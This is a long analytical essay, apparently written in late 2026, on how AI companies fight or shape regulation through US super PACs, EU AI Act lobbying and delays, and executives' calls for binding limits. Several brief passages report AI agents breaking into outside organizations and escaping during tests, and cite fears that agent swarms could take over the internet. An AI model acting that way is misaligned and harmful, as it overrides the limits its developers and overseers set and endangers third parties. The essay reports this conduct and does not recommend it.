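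Spending on a safe seat can still be worthwhile. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim may be to have a few allies in Congress, since a handful of members can be enough to stop a bill. That fits research on lobbying, which found that the side defending existing policy has a large advantage. The effect of the spending can be measured by how those members vote and which bills they hold up in committee, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027.

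### Money without a name

Super PACs have to disclose their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its own. Public First Action supplied about $24 million of the roughly $30 million that its three super PACs had raised by September. Voters who wanted to know who was paying for Jobs and Democracy's ads could learn only that most of the money came from Public First Action. Anthropic is the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, but its money can't have paid for those ads. Carson says employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies have also given. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized the arrangement, which is in tension with a campaign for more transparency from AI companies.

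Leading the Future's super PACs are more open about their funding than its nonprofit, Build American AI, since nearly all the super PACs' money came from a few named people. Build American AI campaigns against stricter AI rules and organizes what it presents as grassroots support. Citation Needed says it portrays the industry's agenda as having broad public backing. This comes close to being a front group, though its link to Leading the Future is public. Another nonprofit, led by Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump, said it planned to spend $100 million.

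A newly formed corporation can hide a donor even better. In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, a seven-month-old group with no record in the state's politics bought $5 million of television ads. According to *Who’s Spending in Your Congressional Election?*, people trying to identify its backers had to work from the consulting firm it used to buy the ads. They suspected a pro-Israel lobbying group, but an AI company could use the same method.

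### Votes moved and legislators deterred

There is little evidence that spending by AI companies and investors changed the result of any race. The largest attack campaign targeted a candidate who was already behind, the largest general election expenditure backed the losing side, and much of the remaining money went to candidates who would have won anyway. The spending may have decided a close primary that nobody has studied.

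An attack that moves no votes can still deter other politicians, and Kovacevich thinks this was much of the point. Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would target them if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know that it would defend them.

So far, visible reactions suggest that the spending has not deterred politicians from supporting AI regulation. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate. He won his June primary and said he would keep working on the issue. By the autumn, congressional candidates were competing to look tougher on AI, according to Sledge. Illinois legislators passed their audit law almost unanimously in May, while Leading the Future was attacking Bores, but OpenAI's endorsement of the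 bill made it a safe vote. Brown's victory should also make candidates less afraid of industry money, since crypto groups had spent far more against him than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

But examples like Fiefia can't settle whether the spending deters legislators. The politicians who speak up are the ones who weren't deterred, and a legislator who quietly decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record.

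A better test would compare legislators who had reason to fear an attack, who might be those planning to run for Congress or facing a close primary, with similar legislators who didn't, before and after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. Suppose that 20% of each group sponsored strong AI bills before the announcement. Afterward, the share rises to 30% among legislators with no reason to fear an attack, because the public has become more worried about AI, but only to 22% among the others. The threat could then have reduced sponsorship in the second group by 8 percentage points, even though sponsorship rose overall. That conclusion depends on the two groups otherwise changing by the same amount, so researchers would need to check that they had changed similarly in earlier years and on unrelated issues.

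Nobody seems to have published such a study. Testimony from staff who were present would also help, as would dated drafts of bills, particularly if they showed that a sponsor removed an audit or a penalty soon after a super PAC made contact. If exposed legislators kept sponsoring strict bills at the same rate as other legislators, that would be good evidence that the spending had not deterred them.

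## The European Union: a code of practice and postponed duties

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, before any American state had a binding safety rule for frontier developers. Companies that disliked the act could no longer stop it, so they tried to influence its details, its start dates and how strictly officials would enforce it. In terms of the decision rule, the probability of the act passing was already 100%, and companies could only try to lower its cost. A delay lowers the cost even if the text never changes. If a duty would cost a company €12 million a year, a delay of 16 months saves it €16 million.

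One part of the act binds companies that sell or use AI systems for "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring. Another binds developers of general-purpose models. These developers must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Only this last duty is a binding safety rule on severe risks.

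### What lobbying changed before the act passed

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, hardly mentioned general-purpose models in its 2021 proposal, so the fight over them came late. One European researcher told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise the computing threshold for advanced models and define the open-source exemption broadly. A European think tank executive worried about rules that would apply to deployers, the businesses that use a model, but not to its developers. A bank, for example, would then be responsible for the behavior of a model it could not inspect. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers instead of binding rules, which was roughly what the French developer Mistral AI wanted.

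The attempt to move the duties failed, and the final act puts them on developers. The threshold also stayed fairly low. The act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would not have covered it.

Open-source developers got part of what they wanted. The act exempts them from most of the documentation duties but not from the copyright and training-data duties, and the exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk. Nonprofits and academics had also asked for an exemption, so it isn't clear how much of it is due to the companies.

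The developers may have gained more from the act's stating the systemic-risk duties in only a few general sentences. It leaves the details to a code of practice, so the argument shifted to the code.

### Who wrote the code, and how it changed

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. The first draft came out in November 2024. The final code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

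Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported in April 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. One reason for the extra meetings was that developers know which tests are practical and would have to carry them out. But the Yackees found that American business did best in this kind of detailed drafting.

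The safety chapter changed most in its list of risks that every signatory must assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies should merely consider, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested. The final code requires every signatory to assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which ones they identify.

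The final code still calls for outside evaluation of advanced models, with two exceptions. A company can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception addresses the shortage of auditors that was a concern in Illinois, but a company might also be able to use it after only a cursory search.

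Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. This requirement seems to have mattered after the Hugging Face hack. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, whereas California officials said their law did not require a report. So although the code was weakened on discrimination, it remained stricter about severe risks than similar American state laws.

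### Who signed, and what they got for it

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the code of practice. Google signed but warned that the act and the code could slow down AI in Europe.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the act and the code would badly harm innovation, and it objected particularly to the copyright rules. Meta signed nothing. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the act. These reasons are hard to test from outside, but xAI's choice suggests that copyright can be a bigger obstacle than safety for a company that trains on large amounts of other people's work.

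A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the act. Signing gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies, while one that refuses has to find another way and persuade the AI Office that it is good enough. The Commission also promised signatories some patience during the first year, and under the act it must take their commitments into account when it sets fines. Outside Europe, OpenAI asked California to accept the code as a substitute for state rules.

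The code is voluntary, but the law came first, and officials can penalize a signatory for failing to meet the legal duties behind the code. This differs from self-regulation as it is usually understood, which is meant to forestall a law.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the first formal amendments to the act in November 2025, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the national governments reached a deal on May 7, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and the amendments took effect on July 27, less than a week before the main high-risk duties would have started.

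| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for newer systems | August 2, 2026 | unchanged |
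| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or seeing a deepfake | August 2, 2026 | unchanged |
| Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | unchanged |

The Omnibus relaxed parts of the law, but it also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement as well. The office now supervises many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

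Still, the delay leaves job applicants without the act's rules for testing and human oversight of hiring systems until the end of 2027. Someone unfairly rejected by such a system in September 2026, for example, could not rely on those rules.

### Administrative necessity or a concession

The argument that the delay was necessary rests on technical standards. The act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn them into specifications engineers could follow. They missed their 2025 deadline. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what would satisfy a regulator, and small companies could least afford legal advice. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also says that effective enforcement depends on member states appointing national authorities and funding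 them properly.

But companies had asked for a delay before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused within days, then proposed a delay four months later. According to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Omnibus was one of ten packages meant to simplify EU laws at the request of national leaders, so the pressure for lighter rules went well beyond AI. The New York Times, as summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), likewise found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the act down.

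The American government pushed in the same direction. Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI rules at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google. Yet the Omnibus did not change the rules on general-purpose models, even though these bind American frontier developers most directly and European companies had wanted them postponed too. This suggests that neither American pressure nor corporate lobbying alone decided the outcome.

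Under the Commission's original proposal for the delay, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied six months after it confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. Parliament and the governments made that last date the fixed start date. If the standards were ready on January 1, 2027, the duties would have started that July under the proposal, but they start five months later under the final law. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the delay no longer depends on whether the standards are ready, which was the reason for it. However, legislators shortened the extra time for marking AI-generated content from the proposed six months to four.

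Some delay therefore looks necessary, but its length was a political choice that favored the companies. This suggests that the companies had influence, but there is little evidence of regulatory capture. Officials had an independent reason to act, elected legislators approved the change in public, and the delay has an end date. The case that the EU was conceding to the companies would be much stronger if it postponed the duties again after the standards were ready.

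### How the AI Office has used its powers

Developers had to follow the rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the office's approach that year as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

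Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that leading commercial developers published only broad descriptions of their training data, while the open-source company Hugging Face published detailed ones. This fits Oliver's expectation that companies resist more when enforcement is weak.

The prospect of enforcement may have had some effect before August. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying the office would, if needed, make sure it got access once its powers began. Stan reports that the two sides reached an agreement in June. Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of Parliament about Mythos's cyber risks, reportedly because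 of the short notice. In California, Anthropic had been the more cooperative of the two companies.

The AI Office can now demand documents, inspect a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with €20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

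So far the office has mostly asked questions:

- On August 24, 2026, it sent its first formal requests. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.
- On September 11, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not raised recalls in connection with specific incidents before.
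- By mid-October, it had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had each broken into outside organizations during testing. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
- In November, it asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.
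- On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January.

The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It hasn't announced a fine or recall under these powers.

A fine over the summer's hacks could be hard to defend in court. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the act, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment instead. The European exemption could leave the same kind of gap as California's narrow definition of an incident, although in this case the company notified the authorities.

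The other weakness is staffing. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, has said that enforcement isn't at the level he would like. In a November open letter, several civil society groups pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

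Four months of questions may be a sensible start, because the office would probably lose a badly prepared case and be weakened by the loss. How it responds to answers it finds unsatisfactory will be a better measure of its independence.

### Whether companies have left or threatened to

OpenAI's Sam Altman made the best-known threat to leave Europe. In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, he said OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating there if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

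Some companies have delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google released its Bard chatbot there months later than in the United States, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time was over training on Europeans' posts, so privacy law was probably a bigger obstacle than the AI Act. No frontier developer is known to have withheld a model from Europe because of the act's rules on systemic risk.

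A company can also try to keep its European customers while moving the regulated activity elsewhere, which is called regulatory arbitrage. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, and so avoided European copyright liability for the scanning while keeping the service available in Europe. They expect arbitrage to be cheaper for digital services than for physical goods, but find it still relatively rare, partly because governments can extend their laws to conduct abroad.

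The AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it, and its preamble says the copyright duty applies regardless of where the training took place. A company that wants European customers therefore couldn't avoid these duties by moving a training run to Texas, though the research exemption might still cover models it uses only internally.

Companies also have less room to choose a lenient regulator inside the EU. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, while other member states bore some of the costs. For general-purpose models, the AI Office enforces the rules across the EU, so a developer can't gain much by basing itself in Ireland.

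Suppose the developer with €20 billion in revenue earns a quarter of it in Europe and makes a 20% profit there. Leaving Europe altogether would cost it €1 billion a year in profit, more than the largest possible fine of €600 million, so a threat to leave over fines alone is not very believable. The threat would be more believable if a rule forced the company to redesign a model or delay it for months, or if the company made little money in Europe.

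## When AI companies ask for binding rules

In the second half of 2026, the leaders of several frontier developers asked governments to help slow them down. This is much less familiar than a company threatening to leave in order to fight a rule.

Staff at the leading AI labs called for government action before their employers did. On July 28, they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter soon had signers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming burst of progress to a runaway nuclear chain reaction (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote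 that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his own call for a slower pace of AI development. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the agents behind the Hugging Face hack had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

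### The November proposal

On November 30, Amodei followed up with an outline for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. His plan has five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents.
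- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee, much as supervisors work inside some banks.
- A significantly more capable model couldn't help build the next one until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days.
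- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

This goes well beyond the laws of California, New York and Illinois, none of which lets the state stop a release in advance. Amodei also wants federal law to set mainly a minimum standard and leave existing liability unchanged, so a company that followed every rule could still be sued for negligence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both passages and strongly agrees, though he criticizes Anthropic's safety efforts overall. OpenAI had supported nearly the opposite position on liability in Illinois that spring.

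*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and wrote about limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) also names Microsoft among the companies whose leaders called for limits.

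### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture." He had answered the September call by telling the labs to go ahead and slow down without pretending they needed permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Sacks thinks product liability should discipline AI companies and opposes a system of government approval (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

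Some people share Sacks's suspicion even though they want much more regulation than he does. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Congress hasn't passed Amodei's plan or anything like it, so it is too early to say that the charge has come true. The charge is reasonable as a forecast, but anyone making it needs to explain how the plan would enrich Anthropic at the public's expense.

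Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is also hard to act on, because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to the others, and labs that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support, and Saunders reports that the labs had asked for antitrust relief. Sacks's suspicion is more plausible here, because an agreement to improve products more slowly could be profitable, like the price-fixing Stigler described. A pace that officials set and outsiders verify would carry less of this risk than one the labs negotiated among themselves.

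### Altman's 2023 call for licensing

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, the agency could revoke a company's license if it broke the agency's safety standards. He also said new rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source projects.

OpenAI was less enthusiastic about specific rules. That June, TIME reported that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. OpenAI then opposed California's SB 1047, which was milder in most respects than a licensing requirement. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous." A year later, OpenAI was supporting mandatory audits in Illinois, and by November 2026 it was asking for limits again.

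OpenAI's support for strict rules was strongest when no bill was close to passing, weakened when legislators wrote one, and recovered after several states had acted. If OpenAI had been driven mainly by worry about the technology, its support should have risen more or less steadily as the models became more dangerous. Altman could have decided by 2025 that licensing was unworkable or would help China, but the timing of these shifts counts against that explanation.

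### Three explanations and what each predicts

A company might ask for binding rules because its leaders are sincerely worried. It might also want to raise its rivals' costs, a strategy that the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named in 1983. A rule that costs a company money can still be profitable for it if the rule costs competitors more. Or the company might expect a rule anyway and want to control what it requires, as in the decision rule described earlier, where weakening a bill was cheaper than fighting it.

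| What to check | Sincere concern | Raising rivals' costs | Controlling a coming rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators strengthen the bill | support survives | support survives if rivals bear more of the added cost | support fades once the bill is stricter than what would have passed anyway |
| Cost to the company | can be high | lower than the cost to rivals | low, since the rule mostly requires what the company already does |
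| Small entrants | exempt unless their models are dangerous | covered | whatever helps the preferred version pass |
| Conflict with allies | company accepts it | company accepts it if the market gains are larger | company avoids it |

These motives often coexist. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so even sincere caution has a commercial benefit. The employees' letter is fairly good evidence that people inside the labs are really worried, because one signature out of 1,200 does almost nothing to improve an employer's market position. The letter doesn't show why the executives agreed, though.

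### When a bill gets stricter

General calls for limits are cheap, so a better test is how each company treated particular rules.

| Company | General calls for limits | Response to particular rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September and November 2026 | got SB 1047 softened, then found it probably worth its costs; endorsed SB 53 and Illinois's audits |
| OpenAI | 2023, and again in late 2026 | opposed SB 1047; backed a liability shield in Illinois, then audits |
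| Google DeepMind | September and November 2026 | Google opposed SB 1047 and signed the European code with a warning |
| Microsoft | endorsed licensing in 2023; joined the 2026 calls | signed the European code; little public record on the state bills |
| Meta | none from the company, though some employees signed the letter | opposed SB 1047 and refused the European code |
| xAI | Musk backed the September call | Musk supported SB 1047; xAI signed only the European code's safety chapter |

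Musk supported SB 1047, a strict bill that would have covered xAI. This looks like the clearest case of an AI company's leader asking for rules that would bind his own company, but he may also have had a competitive motive. xAI was behind its main competitors at the time, and a company that is behind can gain from slowing everyone down. Similar doubts arose in 2023, when Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause shortly after incorporating xAI.

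Anthropic's record looked better than most until October 2026, when Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would also have let labs pay their own evaluators and preempted some state laws.

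In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. After the administration's action against Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had a direct interest in a narrow blocking power, which would have protected it from a repeat. Better due process would also have protected it.

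Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated proposals the company had made months earlier and didn't include everything it wanted. He said Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This is a partial defense, since lobbyists do ask for what they think can pass. But legislators usually bargain an opening proposal down, so it is odd for a company that wants strict rules to start with weak ones.

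Anthropic promised revisions within days, and the November outline is much stricter. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reports that on December 7, Amodei conceded that the draft's preemption clause was too broad and that Anthropic shouldn't have made the document look like a complete bill. He denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter regulation. But by the time he published the stricter outline, safety advocates had attacked the draft and Democrats had won Congress. The change therefore fits an attempt to control a coming rule about as well as it fits sincere concern.

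### Whether the rules would cost the company anything

Anthropic has started to follow parts of its plan. It gave outside evaluators access in October and says it won't use a new frontier model to improve future models for 14 days after training. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

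The offered 14-day delay is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. But the gap doesn't prove insincerity, because a company can reasonably accept a 60-day delay if its rivals must wait too and refuse one that lets them overtake it.

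A bigger problem is that even the full waiting period may not slow AI development much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. These figures depend on one speculative forecasting model, but they suggest that the waiting period would set the labs back less than it seems to.

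Who gains would depend on which models had to wait. If the rule covered only models that advance the frontier, as in Anthropic's voluntary version, the leader would lose time while its rivals caught up. If it covered every developer's new models, the leader would probably keep its lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked for the race to slow down.

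Anthropic's voluntary steps show that the company will accept some costs before any law requires it. But they may also give it a commercial reason to want a mandate, because it has already paid for evaluators and new procedures and would spend less to comply than a rival starting from nothing. DuPont's lead in substitutes for CFCs gave it a similar advantage.

### Small entrants and open-weight developers

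An established company that wanted to use regulation to keep out new competitors would want the rules to cover those competitors. The state laws mostly don't cover them, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold ($500 million in California and Illinois). This considerably weakens the case that AI companies ask for binding rules to keep competitors out, though that motive remains possible.

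Critics reply that small companies hope to grow. Suppose compliance costs every covered company $15 million a year. A developer with $400 million in revenue would fall below the threshold and pay nothing, one with $600 million would pay 2.5% of its revenue, and one with $20 billion would pay less than 0.1%. At a 25% margin, the largest developer would come out ahead with just over $60 million in extra sales. So the rule could strain companies that had just passed the threshold, even though it exempted startups.

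Computing thresholds can also cover more companies over time. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked draft set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and that Sacks warned it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His concern is reasonable for any fixed threshold. If computing power became 30% cheaper every year, a training run that costs $50 million today would cost about $12 million in four years. Legislators could address this by raising the threshold regularly or adding a revenue test.

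The objection is harder to answer for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't monitor or recall the copies, so rules that assume continuing control favor companies that keep their models on their own servers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their leading models. A revenue exemption doesn't help a company as large as Meta, and an exempt startup could still lose the free model it builds on. But the fact that nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model is also a good reason to test it strictly before release. We therefore can't infer from the burden on open-weight developers whether a rule's supporters want safety or less competition.

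### The price with allies

Anthropic has clearly annoyed people whose goodwill would help it. The White House's allies treat its proposals as self-serving, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside the company. Amodei and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed all year over China and open-source AI (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic's leaked draft bill then angered safety advocates too, some of them "viscerally" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Investors seem less bothered. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the waiting period, although one morning's price could reflect many other things.

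OpenAI has lost less support, partly because its leaders have kept allies on both sides. Brockman signed the November call for limits after helping to fund the super PAC network that attacked Alex Bores. The executives of Google DeepMind and Microsoft don't seem to have lost any important allies over their statements, and Meta hasn't asked for anything that would alienate one.

A desire to control a coming rule explains OpenAI's record better than either alternative. Anthropic is harder to classify, because it has accepted real losses and made enemies but asked for a weak bill when it thought few people were paying attention. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will support bills that contain his five elements and use federal law mainly as a floor. The new Congress can test that promise by writing such a bill with a broader power to block models than Anthropic's draft allowed.

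## What the cases share and what they predict about each kind of safety rule

Anthropic has promised to support strict bills, but those bills are not yet finished. The best guide to how it and its rivals will respond is how they responded to earlier bills. The table places each of those responses on Oliver's scale, where "manipulation" includes ordinary lobbying.

| Case | Threat | First response | Fallback | Result | Oliver's scale |
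|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers, 2024–2026 | towns refuse zoning or permits | keep plans confidential and court officials | pay for a benefit agreement, or hold on until refused | record building, many delays | avoidance and manipulation, then compromise |
| SB 1047, 2024 | audits, shutdown ability, large fines | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic sought amendments | not needed after the veto | no law | manipulation; compromise by Anthropic |
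| SB 53, 2025 | a milder California law | trade groups opposed it; OpenAI sought a substitute; Anthropic endorsed it | public acceptance | law without audits | manipulation, then acquiescence |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | a ban on unreasonably risky releases | trade groups sought a veto | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the rewrite | law without the ban | manipulation, then acquiescence |
| Illinois, 2026 | some kind of state safety law | OpenAI backed a liability shield | OpenAI backed audits | first state audit law | manipulation, then acquiescence |
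| Preemption, 2025–2026 | differing state laws | allies tried must-pass bills | an executive order and lawsuits, then federal duties in exchange | no federal law | manipulation, then compromise |
| Midterms, 2026 | legislators who want strict rules | Leading the Future attacked one sponsor and backed likely winners | spend less in the general election | its candidates lost the known close races | manipulation |
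| EU AI Act, 2023–2026 | duties on model developers | some companies sought codes of conduct instead | shape the code and ask for delay | model duties kept, high-risk duties postponed | manipulation, then acquiescence; Meta defied the code |
| Calls for limits, 2026 | a stricter Congress after visible incidents | leaders asked for binding rules | Anthropic promised to revise a weak draft bill | no law yet | acquiescence or manipulation, depending on motive |

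### Regularities and exceptions

In six of the nine cases, companies or their allies first tried to avoid or block a demand, then accepted some version of it and worked on the terms. The decision rule predicts this order, because weakening a rule saves more as the rule becomes more likely to pass.

Companies most readily accept duties they already perform, such as publishing a safety framework. They resist rules that let an outsider judge their safeguards, stop a model or sue. But the early laws may also have been mild because even their supporters asked for little. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic and other safety advocates focused on measures like transparency because nothing more had seemed possible.

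The big labs and the trade groups often disagree in public. In New York and Illinois, trade groups fought bills that OpenAI and Anthropic later supported in some form. This may be because the groups have many members who dislike AI regulation in general and whom a frontier law would never cover. A company may also leave unpopular opposition to its trade group. Google and Meta belonged to groups that opposed SB 53, so a company's own statements may understate the opposition it helps to pay for.

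The companies also differ from one another, though not consistently. Anthropic was more cooperative than OpenAI in California but less so in Europe. Meta has been the most consistent opponent. Some in the industry have also supported more regulation. Musk supported SB 1047, the strictest of the California bills, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face hack.

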